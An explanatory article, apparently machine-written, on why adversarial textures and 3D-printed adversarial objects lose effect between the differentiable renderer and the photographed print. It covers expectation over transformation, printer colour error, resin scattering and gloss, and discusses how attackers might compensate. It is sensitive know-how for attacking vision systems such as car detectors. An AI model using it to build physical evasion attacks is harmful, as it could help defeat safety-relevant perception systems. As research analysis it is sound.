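# Why adversarial objects lose strength between the renderer and the real world

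## How a digital texture becomes a photographed object

An adversarial object is a physical object whose surface pattern or shape an attacker has optimised to make a computer vision model give a wrong output, though people usually still recognise it. Adversarial objects developed from adversarial examples, image files with small, calculated changes that change a model's prediction. *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a survey of more than 100 studies, dates the first adversarial image files to 2014 and the first printed and photographed ones to 2017. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) then extended the work to three-dimensional objects, including a 3D-printed turtle that an image classifier usually labelled a rifle.

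Attackers design adversarial patterns on a computer because testing thousands of candidates on real prints would take far too long. The finished print often works less well than its rendering because of what happens between the texture file and the photograph.

### From file to photograph

An attacker who wants a classifier to label a toy boat "teapot" starts with a texture, an image file that software wraps around a digital model of the boat. Each pixel holds red, green and blue values between 0 and 1. The attacker can choose any values in that range, including those for colours that no printer can reproduce.

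A renderer, a program that computes an image from a 3D scene, then draws the boat from some viewpoint under some light. Attackers want a differentiable renderer, which also returns gradients that show how much the model's output would change if each value in the texture rose slightly. *RenderBender* (Hull, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 28 works related to such attacks and found that texture was manipulated most often, in 15 of them, while only two manipulated the light.

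Realism and gradients have tended to come from different programs. According to *UNDREAM* (2025), simulators such as the driving simulator CARLA offer complex weather but no gradients, while differentiable renderers offer gradients but restricted scenes. *Tex3D* (2026), an attack on models that control robots, uses one of each. The simulator MuJoCo draws the whole scene, Nvidia's differentiable renderer Nvdiffrast draws the patterned object, and the attack pastes the object back into the scene. If both programs leave out an effect, such as the shadow of the boat's cabin on its deck, the optimisation does not account for it.

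The printer reproduces the texture in ink or resin. It replaces colours outside its gamut (the set of colours it can produce in a given material) and merges details finer than its resolution. Its colours can also drift from one print to the next, as Athalye and colleagues found with commercial 3D printing. The material it prints on matters too. Wang and colleagues expect smooth art paper to preserve a pattern better than whiteboard paper because it takes ink better.

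The finished surface may be glossy, slightly translucent, or ridged where the printer laid down its layers, and the texture file records none of this. Light from a window or a lamp has a colour and a direction, and may reach only part of the hull. The camera adds blur, sensor noise and an exposure setting. It also limits detail, so a boat that spans 60 pixels of a photograph cannot show all the detail in a pattern 500 pixels wide. Software then resizes the photograph to the model's input size, which averages away more of the fine structure.

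Wang and colleagues compress this chain into one line. With their symbols written out as words:

$$x_{\text{photo}} = x + \text{Resample}\big(\text{Manufacture}(\delta),\, c\big)$$

Here $x$ is the original scene, $\delta$ is the digital pattern and $c$ is the conditions of the photograph. Manufacturing covers the printer and the material, and re-sampling covers light, viewpoint and camera. A purely digital attack has neither step, so the pattern reaches the model exactly as the optimiser produced it.

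### Why a tuned pattern is fragile

The optimiser uses the gradient to choose a direction of change for every pixel. Each change contributes almost nothing, but the attack works because thousands of contributions add up. For example, an invented model might multiply each of 10,000 pixel values by a weight of +0.1 or −0.1 and sum the results. If the attacker shifts every pixel by 0.01 in the direction that matches its weight, the score rises by 10,000 × 0.001 = 10. If a blur or a small shift of the image then scrambles which change lands on which weight, about half the contributions turn negative and the score typically changes by only around 0.1. Real networks are not linear, so this example is greatly simplified, but it shows how a distortion too slight for a person to notice can remove nearly all of an attack's effect.

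An ordinary boat texture does not depend on such exact alignment. A model trained on many photographs of boats has seen them at different angles and exposures, so its boat score tolerates those changes. Training does not give it the same tolerance for an adversarial pattern created afterwards. Athalye and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which adversarial images from standard methods often stopped working after minor transformations. In their own tests, the classifier recognised the unpatterned 3D prints in every photograph they sampled. Partly because adversarial patterns are this fragile, most physical attacks use visible, patch-like textures instead of near-invisible noise, as Wang and colleagues note.

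### Optimising for the average photograph

A standard attack maximises the probability that the model assigns to a target class for one image, while keeping that image within a small distance of the original. Expectation over transformation (EOT), which Athalye and colleagues introduced, replaces the single image with a whole distribution of images:

$$\underset{x'}{\arg\max}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[\log P(y^{*}\mid t(x'))\big]\;-\;\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[d\big(t(x'),\,t(x)\big)\big]$$

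The original texture is $x$ and the adversarial one is $x'$. The attacker chooses $T$, a distribution of transformations, and each $t$ drawn from it turns a texture into an image that the model might receive, such as the object at a random angle, slightly too dark and with some noise. $P(y^{*}\mid t(x'))$ is the probability that the model assigns to the target class $y^{*}$ for that image. The function $d$ measures how different the images $t(x)$ and $t(x')$ look, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily visible change is penalised. Athalye and colleagues used distance in LAB for $d$, because equal distances in this colour space correspond roughly to equal perceived differences.

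The optimiser estimates these averages by sampling, because they can't be computed exactly. At each step it draws a batch of transformations (40 renderings for the 3D objects), averages the gradients and adjusts the texture slightly to improve the average. Athalye and colleagues first tried this on flat images. They took 1,000 photographs, assigned each a random target class, and tested each resulting adversarial image under 1,000 random combinations of rotation by up to 22.5 degrees, rescaling, noise and other changes. On average, the classifier chose the target class 96.4% of the time.

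That figure holds for the distribution they optimised over. If $T$ contains no shadows, the objective does not favour patterns that survive them. The average can also hide views from which the attack fails. In *R-PGA*, a method for covering cars in adversarial camouflage, Lou, Liang and colleagues (2026) mapped the camera angles at which three EOT-based camouflages failed, and found that the failures clustered in similar regions. They attributed this to the car's shape, its uncamouflaged parts, and an optimiser that gives no extra weight to hard views, none of which perfect printing would change.

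### An image that is linear in the texture

EOT needs gradients through the renderer, and Athalye and colleagues found a shortcut. Once pose, camera and the other parameters have fixed values, every pixel of their rendering is a weighted sum of texture pixels plus a constant:

$$\text{image} = Mx + b$$

The texture $x$ is a single column of numbers. Each row of the matrix $M$ holds the weights for one pixel of the image, and nearly all of them are zero because a pixel shows only a small patch of texture. The vector $b$ holds the background. An ordinary renderer already computes which point of the texture lands on which pixel, which is enough to build $M$ and $b$ for each pose. The gradient with respect to the texture is the gradient with respect to the image multiplied by the transpose of $M$.

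For the printed objects, the simulation added random brightness changes, random errors in each colour channel and camera noise. It covers rotation, perspective, and photographs that are too dark or too red overall. It does not model highlights that slide across the surface as the camera moves, shadows that cover half the object, or light that enters the plastic and comes out a millimetre away.

The linear form explains only part of the gap. For a fixed lamp and camera, a better renderer could represent the shadow as smaller weights in $M$ and the highlight as extra light in $b$, and the image would still be linear in the texture. Other effects cannot be represented by any $M$ and $b$. Clipping is nonlinear, and it happens to the texture when a printer replaces out-of-gamut colours with the nearest printable ones, and to the image when the camera sensor saturates. Light that bounces from one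 patch of the boat onto its neighbour picks up both colours, so its brightness depends on the product of two texture values.

### The rendering equation

What a better renderer should put into the image is a question about reflected light. Kajiya (1986), in *The Rendering Equation*, gathered the rendering methods of his time under one formula and treated each as a more or less accurate approximation to its solution. In current notation it reads:

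$$L_o(p,\omega_o) = L_e(p,\omega_o) + \int_{\Omega} f_r(p,\omega_o,\omega_i)\,L_i(p,\omega_i)\,(\omega_i\cdot n)\,d\omega_i$$

- $L_o$ is the light that leaves the surface point $p$ in direction $\omega_o$, toward the camera.
- $L_e$ is light that the surface emits itself, which is zero for an ordinary print.
- The integral adds up light over $\Omega$, the hemisphere of directions $\omega_i$ from which light can arrive.
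- $L_i$ is the light arriving from one such direction. Where something blocks the lamp, the lamp's share of $L_i$ drops out, and the result is a shadow.
- $\omega_i\cdot n$ is the cosine of the angle between the incoming light and the surface normal $n$. Light at a grazing angle spreads over more surface and so counts for less.
- $f_r$ is the BRDF (bidirectional reflectance distribution function), which gives how much of the light from each incoming direction the point reflects into each outgoing one.

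The equation is difficult to solve because the light arriving at one point, $L_i$, is the light leaving another, $L_o$. Kajiya expanded the equation into a series of terms for light straight from the source, light scattered once, light scattered twice, and so on. The classical shading method of the period kept only the first scattering and did not check whether anything blocked the lamp, so it produced no shadows.

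For most materials the BRDF splits into two parts. *4.3 Surface Reflection*, a section of the online textbook on the renderer pbrt, illustrates them with a lemon. Its skin absorbs most blue light and reflects red and green, so it looks yellow from every side, except that from some directions a whiter highlight appears. The yellow is diffuse reflection, from light that enters the material, loses some of its colours to the pigment and leaves in all directions. The highlight is specular reflection, which, as the University of Illinois' course notes *Physically-based Rendering* explain, bounces off the outer boundary without entering. In symbols:

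$$f_r = \frac{a}{\pi} + f_s(\omega_o,\omega_i;\,r) \qquad\Rightarrow\qquad L_o = \frac{a}{\pi}\,E + \int_{\Omega} f_s\,L_i\,(\omega_i\cdot n)\,d\omega_i$$

where $E$ is the total light arriving at the point, with the cosine included, and the print emits nothing. The albedo $a$ is the share of incoming light that the surface reflects diffusely, one number per colour channel. It is the closest physical counterpart of a value in the texture file. The diffuse term scales with albedo, as $Mx$ does. For plastics and resins the specular term adds roughly the same light whatever the pattern underneath, so it belongs in $b$.

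Suppose two neighbouring patches on a boat would have brightness 0.2 and 0.6 in a photograph. A highlight that adds 0.8 raises them to 1.0 and 1.4. A camera that saturates at 1.0 records both as white, so the photograph loses the pattern.

Roughness, the parameter $r$, sets how widely the highlight spreads. *9.6 Roughness Using Microfacet Theory*, from the same textbook, models a rough surface as a collection of facets too small for a camera to resolve. The highlight is small and intense when the facets line up, and it widens and dims as they point in more directions, until the surface looks matte. A single roughness value may describe a 3D print badly because, according to the textbook's chapter *9 Reflection Models*, 3D printing tends to produce surfaces that reflect differently when turned under the same light. The BRDF also assumes that light leaves the surface where it entered, which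 is not true of translucent materials.

### Measuring what gets lost

Attacks on classifiers are usually measured by their success rate, the share of images that the model misclassifies as the attacker intended. A targeted attack succeeds only when the model predicts the attacker's chosen class, such as "teapot", while an untargeted attack succeeds when it predicts any wrong class.

Object detectors draw boxes around objects and give each box a confidence score, so researchers measure them with average precision (AP). Under AP@0.5, a box counts as correct if the area it shares with the true box is at least half the area the two cover together. Researchers rank the boxes by confidence, then average precision (the share of boxes that are correct) over rising levels of recall (the share of true objects found) to get a number between 0 and 1. A lower AP@0.5 means a stronger attack. In the simulated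 tests of Lou and colleagues, which included fog, darkness and views from directly overhead, six detectors averaged 0.61 on a car with no camouflage and 0.07 on the car with their camouflage.

Models therefore make errors that the attack did not cause, and a fair comparison subtracts them. The way to do so is with a control object, one of the same size and material with an unoptimised pattern, photographed in the same way. The fabrication gap is the attack rate in simulation minus the attack rate of the manufactured object, each net of its control:

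$$\text{gap} = (s_{\text{sim}} - k_{\text{sim}}) - (s_{\text{real}} - k_{\text{real}})$$

with $s$ for the attacked object and $k$ for the control. Take an untargeted attack with invented numbers. The classifier mislabels the patterned boat in 90% of renderings and a plain boat in 10%, a net effect of 80 points. After printing, it mislabels the patterned boat in 65% of photographs and the plain one in 25%, because the room is dim. The net effect is now 40 points and the fabrication gap is 40 points. Comparing 90 with 65 directly would have put the loss at 25. With AP@0.5 the net effect is the control's score minus the patterned object's, since the attack pushes the score down.

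Researchers disagree about how much of the gap between rendering and reality remains. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* (2026) says recent differentiable renderers have "substantially bridged" it, while Lou and colleagues, two months earlier, called existing camouflage methods brittle under changing views and light. The open questions are how large the fabrication gap is, which mismatch between rendering and reality weakens attacks most, and whether better measurement or better rendering closes the gap. Researchers have proposed four remedies. Randomisation, the EOT approach, treats errors in colour, light and camera as noise and searches for a pattern that works across all of them. A second approach prints samples, measures how the printer and material change each colour, and builds the measurements into the optimisation.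 Physically based rendering simulates light in more detail, with explicit albedo, roughness and shadows. A fourth approach learns from photographs of real objects, which already capture the physics that a renderer would have to model.

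## Colour error, translucency and surface finish in full-colour 3D prints

A 3D printer shifts the colours of an adversarial texture, blends neighbouring ones and adds a surface finish, all before lighting or a camera affects it. Most measurements of these changes come from people trying to make accurate surgical training models, design prototypes or copies of paintings. Their results still give a fair idea of what printing does to an adversarial pattern, because an attacker would use much the same printers.

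### How printers make colour

Full-colour printers build every colour from a few inks or resins, usually cyan, magenta, yellow and black (CMYK) together with white. In binder jetting, the printer spreads a thin layer of powder and jets coloured liquid binders onto it. According to *Preparation and Characterization of Color Photocurable Resins*, the binders define the shape and the colours at once, layer by layer. The inks sit on a nearly opaque white base, so light does not travel far inside the object. However, binder jetting gives a rougher surface and a lower resolution than jetted resin, according to Brunton, Arikan and Urban (2015) in *Pushing the Limits of 3D Color Printing*.

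Material jetting builds an object from droplets of liquid resin that harden under ultraviolet light. The resin itself is coloured, so the colour continues below the surface. Each voxel (the smallest block the printer can place) holds exactly one resin, so the printer makes orange by scattering yellow, magenta and white voxels in a fine pattern that blends at a distance. This technique, called halftoning, is also used in paper printing. On the Stratasys J750, a widely studied material-jetting printer, a voxel measures about 85 × 85 × 27 micrometres.

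An attacker can also print a plain model and colour it afterwards. *Towards Spatially Varying Gloss Reproduction for 3D Printing* (Piovarči, Foshey and colleagues, 2020) mentions transferring ink to the object through a thin water-soluble film and moulding a printed plastic sheet over it with heat. A printed sticker is the simplest option. All three methods keep the colour in a thin outer layer, which should limit sideways blurring, but a flat film has to stretch to cover a curved surface, and the pattern stretches with it.

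Desktop printers that melt plastic filament are the cheapest and crudest option. *Revisiting Monocular In-Hand Object Scanning* (2026) describes printing scanned, fully coloured objects on such a machine. The slicer, the program that turns a model into printing instructions, reduced all the surface colours to those of four filaments. Small prints also lost thin parts, such as a toy's pigtails. A fine adversarial texture would come out as a few flat patches of colour.

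Resin printers lose the darkest and lightest colours too. Brunton and colleagues printed with cyan, magenta, yellow and white resins on a Stratasys Objet500 Connex3, which had no slot left for black. The darkest colour they could reach had a lightness L* of about 32, on a scale from 0 (black) to 100 (perfect white), so it reflected about 7% of the light. The whitest block in a more recent test on a J750 had an L* of 87.8, which means it reflected about 72%. A printer with both limits would print a texture pattern that alternates between 0 and 1 as one that alternates between 0.07 and 0.72, leaving about two-thirds of the original contrast. Newer printers have a black resin, so dark colours have improved since 2015.

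A resin printer surrounds much of the object with support material, which the user has to wash off after printing, and the residue changes the surface. Elek, Sumin and colleagues (2017), in *Scattering-aware Texture Reproduction for 3D Printing*, found that this residue significantly distorted the appearance of their J750 prints. They added a few transparent layers on top, sanded off the residue with fine sandpaper and sprayed each print with clear lacquer to get a smooth, reproducible finish. A print made from the same file will have a different surface if someone skips these steps or sands less evenly.

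### Measured colour errors

Printing researchers express colour error as Delta E, a distance between two colours in the CIELAB colour space, whose axes are lightness (L*), red against green (a*) and yellow against blue (b*). A difference of about 1 is roughly the smallest that people notice. The current standard formula, CIEDE2000, is:

$$\Delta E_{00} = \sqrt{\left(\frac{\Delta L'}{K_L S_L}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{\Delta C'}{K_C S_C}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{\Delta H'}{K_H S_H}\right)^2 + R_T\,\frac{\Delta C'}{K_C S_C}\,\frac{\Delta H'}{K_H S_H}}$$

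$\Delta L'$, $\Delta C'$ and $\Delta H'$ are the differences in lightness, chroma (how vivid the colour is) and hue. The $S$ terms correct for the eye's uneven sensitivity, $R_T$ corrects for an interaction between chroma and hue, and the $K$ factors, normally 1, adjust for viewing conditions.

The formula comes from flat samples. According to *Optimizing Parametric Factors in CIELAB and CIEDE2000 Color-Difference Formulas*, the International Commission on Illumination has set up a committee to work out how to adapt it to solid objects. Badar, Vandi and colleagues (2023) already used an adapted version in *Preliminary colour characterisation of a Stratasys J750 digital anatomy printer*. They set $K_L$ to 1.23, which gives lightness errors less weight, and raised the whole result to the power 0.55. Their figures are therefore on a different scale from the two older sets of measurements below.

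| Source | Printer and material | What the researchers compared | Colour error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brunton and colleagues, 2015 | Objet500 Connex3, translucent cyan, magenta, yellow and white resins | Flat prints of a 24-patch colour checker with the nearest printable colours | CIEDE2000: mean 2.3, median 2.2, maximum 6.1 |
| Elek and colleagues, 2017 | J750, Vero Opaque resins | Flat prints sampling the RGB colour range with the nearest printable colours | CIEDE2000: mean 9.2 with the printer's default software, 4.1 with their own colour mapping |
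| Badar and colleagues, 2023 | J750 Digital Anatomy, mainly Vero resins | 33 solid blocks, each in one colour, with the colour in the file | Modified CIEDE2000: 2.1 to 9.5 |

The 2023 errors are much larger than the older ones, although the ranges look similar. Undoing the power of 0.55 turns 2.1 and 9.5 into roughly 4 and 60. Much of the difference arises because Badar and colleagues compared each block with the colour in the file, including colours that the printer cannot make, while the 2015 and 2017 tests first replaced each colour with the nearest printable one. An attacker who optimises a texture without limiting it to printable colours faces the larger error. The blocks also included deliberately difficult cases, such as a translucent cyan, magenta or yellow mixed with 30% black. These came out nearly black, with an L* below 17, although the printer's software had previewed a much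 lighter colour.

Part of the 9.2 reported by Elek and colleagues may reflect a different choice of substitute colours, because they gave the default software the original colours and their own method the printable ones. They also had not fully calibrated their camera. Some of the 2023 error that Badar and colleagues found on translucent blocks may come from their handheld sensor, which reads a small patch of surface. Brunton and colleagues point out that such instruments read translucent prints as too dark, because some of the light enters under the detector and leaves outside its view. They used a calibrated camera and even, diffuse light instead.

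Even when measured perfectly, Delta E describes the colour difference a person would notice. A classifier may react quite differently, so there is no fixed Delta E at which an attack fails.

### Why resin blurs fine patterns

In subsurface scattering, light enters a translucent resin, bounces between pigment particles and can leave the surface somewhere else. A ray that enters a white stripe may travel sideways through a neighbouring cyan stripe and lose its red part there. The white stripe therefore looks slightly cyan, and the boundary between the stripes softens.

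Elek and colleagues measured how far light travels in each resin. They printed slices 0.5 mm and 1 mm thick, laid them over a sharp black-and-white edge, photographed the blurred edge and searched about 34,000 simulated edges for the best match. In the white resin, red light travels about 0.17 mm on average between collisions, green light 0.11 mm and blue light 0.04 mm. The resin absorbs about 0.03% of the green light at each collision and scatters the rest, so light can collide thousands of times before it leaves or is absorbed. The researchers report visible scattering as far as 10 mm into the object. The cyan resin, by contrast, absorbs about 95% of red light at each collision.

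A simplified model shows why fine patterns suffer most. Suppose that scattering blurs the surface like a Gaussian with standard deviation $s$, so that the brightness at position $x$ becomes an average over points $x-u$, with $u$ drawn from that Gaussian. For stripes that vary smoothly as $\cos(2\pi x/p)$, where $p$ is the distance from one stripe to the next, the average is:

$$\mathbb{E}_u\!\left[\cos\frac{2\pi (x-u)}{p}\right] = \cos\frac{2\pi x}{p}\;\mathbb{E}_u\!\left[\cos\frac{2\pi u}{p}\right] = e^{-2\pi^2 s^2/p^2}\,\cos\frac{2\pi x}{p}$$

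The stripes stay where they were, but their contrast shrinks by the exponential factor. With $s$ = 0.4 mm (an illustrative value, not a measurement), stripes 10 mm apart keep 0.97 of their contrast, those 2 mm apart keep 0.45, and those 1 mm apart keep 0.04. Halving the distance between stripes quadruples the exponent, so detail disappears quite suddenly as it gets finer.

This weakens an attack more when the camera is close. If a boat 15 cm long spans 60 pixels of a photograph, each pixel covers 2.5 mm, and the finest stripes the image can record are 5 mm apart. With the same $s$, those stripes keep 88% of their contrast, so the camera limits the detail more than the resin does. If the boat spans 300 pixels, the photograph could record stripes 1 mm apart, but the resin removes nearly all of their contrast. Translucency should therefore matter most for small objects photographed up close,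 and very little for a car seen from across the street.

A single Gaussian doesn't accurately describe the blur in a real resin. Elek and colleagues stress that the blur has a long tail, is often lopsided and changes with the material. In the white resin, red light travels about four times as far as blue light between collisions, so the colour channels blur by different amounts. Because of the long tail, broad patterns may also lose more contrast than the 3% in the example.

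### Errors that change across the object

Some colour errors are the same wherever a colour appears. If the printer can't make a saturated blue, every large blue area on the object shifts to the same substitute. Lighting adds another uniform error, because a mixture of resins can match a target colour under one light and miss it under another. Brunton and colleagues calculated how far their resins shift between standard daylight and standard fluorescent light, after allowing for the eye's adaptation: 4.65 CIEDE2000 units for cyan, 3.24 for magenta, 5.28 for yellow and 0.59 for white. Because each colour shifts by a different amount, the single shift per colour channel that EOT typically samples for a whole image can't fully reproduce even these uniform errors.

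Other errors depend on the position on the object. Brunton and colleagues expected strongly convex parts to come out darker and fine detail in tight hollows to spread. The effect showed most in small prints, such as on the nose of a 5 cm head. Their dyed support material also left a yellow tinge on some sloping and vertical faces. Badar and colleagues found that the top and bottom of their blocks were shinier, while the sides were rougher and had visible layers. Colour error varied little between faces, with a mean of 5.17 on the top and means between 5.31 and 5.37 on the other four, on the modified scale. The difference was statistically significant, but they doubted that it would matter in most applications.

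The material under the surface had a much bigger effect. The blocks were filled with translucent support material by default, and replacing it with white resin reduced the modified error by 4.9 for pure yellow and 2.8 for pure cyan. White blocks, which were already opaque, improved by only 0.2. The same yellow could therefore look different on the thick and thin parts of an object.

The colour errors that are hardest to model in a renderer depend on neighbouring colours. Coloured dots in white resin look larger and darker than the file specifies, an effect called dot gain. Brunton and colleagues printed two cyan squares about 0.34 mm wide, one 9 layers deep and the other 36. The deeper square looked darker and visibly wider. A correction that maps each texture colour to one printed colour can't capture this, because the same white comes out differently beside cyan than beside more white.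 A fixed blur would fit the linear form $Mx+b$, but real scattering doesn't, because the pigments determine how far the light travels and how much of it is absorbed.

Prints can also have random faults. Badar and colleagues saw marks of stray colour on some blocks, and rearranging the print tray did not remove them. They printed two batches, but the second had a different filling, so comparing them can't show how much colour varies between identical prints.

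### Compensating for scattering

Computer graphics researchers have worked on these errors for more than a decade. The halftoning method of Brunton and colleagues addressed colour accuracy first. It uses error diffusion, in which the software rounds each voxel to cyan or no cyan and passes the rounding error to voxels it hasn't processed yet. If an area should be 30% cyan, the first voxel gets no cyan and passes 0.3 to the next. That voxel now has 0.6, so it gets cyan and passes on −0.4. After ten voxels, three are cyan. Real filters spread the error over several neighbours.

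A single layer of such dots would look pale, because light passes through it into the white resin underneath. Brunton and colleagues therefore repeated the colour in 12 layers below the surface and halftoned each one separately, so that cyan dots would not line up into columns and cause dot gain. The share of each resin in the finished prints was mostly within 1% of the intended range. In a test, 30 viewers matched the graininess of the prints to digital noise of only 1 to 2 CIEDE2000 units. The method did not remove the blur from scattering, which the researchers listed as a limitation.

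Elek and colleagues attacked the blur directly, in a loop that resembles the optimisation of an adversarial texture:

1. The software extends the texture downwards into the object and assigns a resin to every voxel.
2. A physical simulation follows light through the voxels and predicts how the print will look.
3. The software subtracts the prediction from the target image and corrects the voxels, starting at the surface.
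4. It repeats the prediction and correction, usually 20 to 25 times, until the match stops improving.

The corrections keep strongly absorbing resins as close to the surface as possible, where they affect their neighbours least. Near an edge, the dark area also narrows with depth. The resulting prints were visibly sharper than the printer's default output, including in direct sunlight, although the simulation had assumed even light from all sides. The gain in sharpness reduced colour accuracy somewhat. On the RGB test, the mean error was 5.7 for the optimised print, 4.1 for the version without the scattering correction and 9.2 for the default. The method handled only flat slabs, and computing a 42 × 42 × 10 mm sample took about an hour on a cluster of 100 processors.

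Sumin, Rittig and colleagues (2019), in *Geometry-Aware Scattering Compensation for 3D Printing*, extended the approach to objects of any shape, including a globe 5 cm across. They first checked the rule about keeping dark resin near the surface by optimising every voxel of very small test patches, which produced the same general arrangement. The rule gave slightly sharper contrast than the full optimisation but a 27% higher overall error (0.152 against 0.120). They also tested thin walls with a different picture on each side, where light passes through and the pictures mix. No arrangement of resins separated the pictures completely. For such places, they proposed a gamut that depends on the local shape, so that the software aims for less extreme colours on a thin fin than on a thick hull.

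The remaining obstacle was computing time, which ran to days on a single machine. In *Neural acceleration of scattering-aware color 3D printing*, Rittig, Sumin and colleagues (2021) replaced the light simulation with a neural network that predicts the scattering. The network ran about 100 times faster with similar quality, so preparing a print took roughly as long as printing it. *Design-Intent Compilation for Heterogeneous Fabrication* (2026) treats these methods as an established final stage that converts a desired colour into an arrangement of materials for a particular printer.

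Scattering correction would help an attacker less than the results suggest. Brunton's and Elek's groups both needed the manufacturer to give them control over individual voxels. *Experimental Investigation of Color Reproduction Quality of Color 3D Printing* describes the printer's automatic colour mapping as the most common method in industry, though not the optimal one, so a print ordered from a commercial service probably gets no scattering correction. Sharpening the texture file before printing needs no special access, and Elek and colleagues found it nearly as good as their own method in low-contrast images. In high-contrast images, it added dark resin around the edges, which caused more colour bleeding.

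The printer's contrast range also limits every kind of compensation. To offset the blur in the example above, stripes 2 mm apart would need about 2.2 times their intended contrast in the print, and stripes 1 mm apart would need more than 23 times. The printer can produce this only if the intended pattern uses a small part of that range. Adversarial textures often push colours towards the extremes, which leaves no room for the correction. For these textures, making the pattern coarser is probably more useful than making the print sharper.

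### Controlling gloss

None of these methods controls how shiny the object is. Resin prints come out glossy by default, as Piovarči and colleagues explain. The printer can produce a matte finish by covering the object with support material, which leaves a rough surface when removed. Either way, the finish also depends on the object's shape. Varying the gloss from point to point would require matte varnishes, but these contain large particles and are too thick for inkjet nozzles, which are typically about 0.02 mm wide.

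One way around this is to print the roughness. Elkhuizen, Essers and colleagues (2019) tried to reproduce the varying shine of old paintings in *Gloss, Color and Topography Scanning for Reproducing a Painting's Appearance*. Piovarči and colleagues summarise this line of work as building up layers of transparent resin on a glossy surface until the texture made it look duller. Gloss units measure how strongly a surface reflects light in the mirror direction. The finish ranged from 85 down to 4 units, but some parts of paintings are more matte than that.

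Piovarči and colleagues instead built a separate machine with wider, valve-controlled nozzles that jet ordinary art-shop varnishes onto an already coloured object. A single layer of varnish gave finishes from 0.9 gloss units (very matte) to 87 (highly glossy). The machine varies gloss at 79 dots per inch, about one dot every 0.3 mm, while the colour underneath can be printed at 600 or more. They demonstrated it on nearly flat reliefs and had to recalibrate each varnish at printing time because even small differences between batches reduced the quality. An attacker with an ordinary resin printer can only choose between glossy and matte, and the support material may still leave some faces duller than others.

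## Highlights, shadows and ambient light that renderers leave out

A printed object's colours are fixed, but the light it reflects to a camera changes with the room and viewpoint. Under a desk lamp, a printed boat has a bright highlight on its hull, a shadow where the cabin blocks the lamp, and a tint from the bulb and the table under it. The camera then adjusts brightness and colour before it saves the image. Many renderers that attackers have used leave out most of these effects.

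### What simple renderers compute

Solving the full rendering equation is slow, so faster renderers use local shading, which computes the colour of each surface point from its material, its orientation and a list of light sources. Local shading leaves out shadows, indirect light and caustics (bright patches where a curved surface focuses light), as Worchel and Alexa (2023) note in *Differentiable Shadow Mapping for Efficient Inverse Graphics*.

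A local renderer can still darken the side of the hull that faces away from the lamp, because that depends only on the angle between the surface and the light. To darken the deck behind the cabin, it would have to check whether anything stands between the deck and the lamp. Shadow mapping, which Worchel and Alexa adapted, does this by drawing the scene from the lamp's position and storing the distance to the nearest surface in every direction. A point on the deck is in shadow if it is farther from the lamp than the stored distance. The renderer has to repeat this test for every point and every lamp.

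*Differentiable Visual Computing* (2019) describes two early differentiable renderers, OpenDR and the Neural 3D Mesh Renderer, that compute only approximate gradients, even for purely diffuse materials under direct light with no shadows. Several car camouflage attacks later used the Neural 3D Mesh Renderer. *RAUCA* (2024), one of these attacks, notes that the renderer uses its own light source and therefore can't reproduce the lighting of the simulated street around the car.

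Some attackers add lighting after rendering, by changing the finished image. Li, Tan and colleagues (2024) object in *Flexible Physical Camouflage Generation Based on a Differential Approach* that this ignores light blocked by other parts of the car and the reflectivity of the paint. Their renderer samples different types of lamp, light intensities and reflectivities. However, it uses Phong shading, a local model that produces highlights but doesn't check for blocked light. The more recent renderer in *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* includes reflections of the surroundings as well as direct light.

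Other attackers paste the pattern into the image without lighting it. *Differentiable Rendering Powered End-to-End Adversarial Attack Evaluation* (Phute, Hull and colleagues, 2025), which introduced UNDREAM, illustrates a common method in which a patch replaces a green rectangle in a finished picture, so it looks the same in sun and in shade. When the patch became part of the simulated scene, its appearance changed and the attack failed. This is a single illustration without success rates, but it involves no printer or real camera, so neither can explain the failure.

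### How strong a highlight is

*Neural Caching of Prefiltered Radiance for Specular Lighting* (2026) gives the standard microfacet formula for the specular part of the BRDF:

$$f_s = \frac{D\,F\,G}{4\,(n\cdot\omega_i)(n\cdot\omega_o)}$$

$D$ measures how many facets point halfway between the lamp and the camera. $F$ is the share of light that a facet reflects, and $G$ is the share that neighbouring facets don't block.

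The simplest case has the lamp and the camera straight in front of the surface. Both cosines in the denominator are then 1. No facet hides another, so $G$ is also 1. For $F$, *PRM* (2024) uses 0.04 for non-metals, a common value. It also uses the GGX model for $D$, whose peak is $1/(\pi a^2)$, where $a$ is a width parameter. The peak of the highlight is therefore:

$$f_s = \frac{0.04}{4\pi a^2} = \frac{0.01}{\pi a^2}$$

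Diffuse reflection is the albedo divided by $\pi$, so the highlight is $0.01/(a^2 \times \text{albedo})$ times as strong as the diffuse reflection:

| Width $a$ | Roughness setting | Highlight relative to a black patch (albedo 0.05) | Highlight relative to a white patch (albedo 0.8) | Turn of the surface that halves the highlight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.32 | 20 | 1.25 | 4° |
| 0.2 | 0.45 | 5 | 0.31 | 8° |
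| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 22° |

The second column follows the convention in *PRM*, where $a$ is the square of a roughness setting between 0 and 1. Not every program squares the setting. If an attacker copies a roughness of 0.1 from a program that squares it into one that doesn't, the simulated highlight will be 100 times too dim at its peak and far too wide.

At $a$ = 0.1, the highlight adds as much light as a perfectly white surface would reflect diffusely. If that surface has brightness 1, the highlight raises the black patch from 0.05 to 1.05 and the white patch from 0.8 to 1.8, so the white patch goes from 16 times as bright as the black patch to 1.7 times as bright. At $a$ = 0.5, the highlight adds 0.04, and the white patch is still about 9 times as bright.

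Image files store brightness on a compressed scale, roughly the light raised to the power 1/2.2, so added light changes dark colours more than bright ones. An extra 0.04 of light raises the stored value of the black patch from 0.26 to 0.33, but that of the white patch only from 0.90 to 0.92. Gloss therefore mainly washes out the dark regions of a pattern.

A highlight outshines a black patch's diffuse reflection only from some views. At $a$ = 0.1, turning the surface by 11 degrees weakens the highlight until the two are equally bright. On a glossy black ball with the camera close to the lamp, the highlight is brighter than the diffuse reflection over about 3.5% of the visible disc. On a flat panel with the same finish, a highlight can wash out the whole pattern from one position and miss it from a few steps away.

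The head-on case is also one of the mildest. If the lamp and the camera are 60 degrees from the surface normal on opposite sides, the camera sees the lamp's mirror reflection. Each facet then reflects about 7% of the light instead of 4%, and the two cosines in the denominator are each 0.5 instead of 1. This makes the highlight about seven times as strong, relative to the diffuse reflection, as it was head-on.

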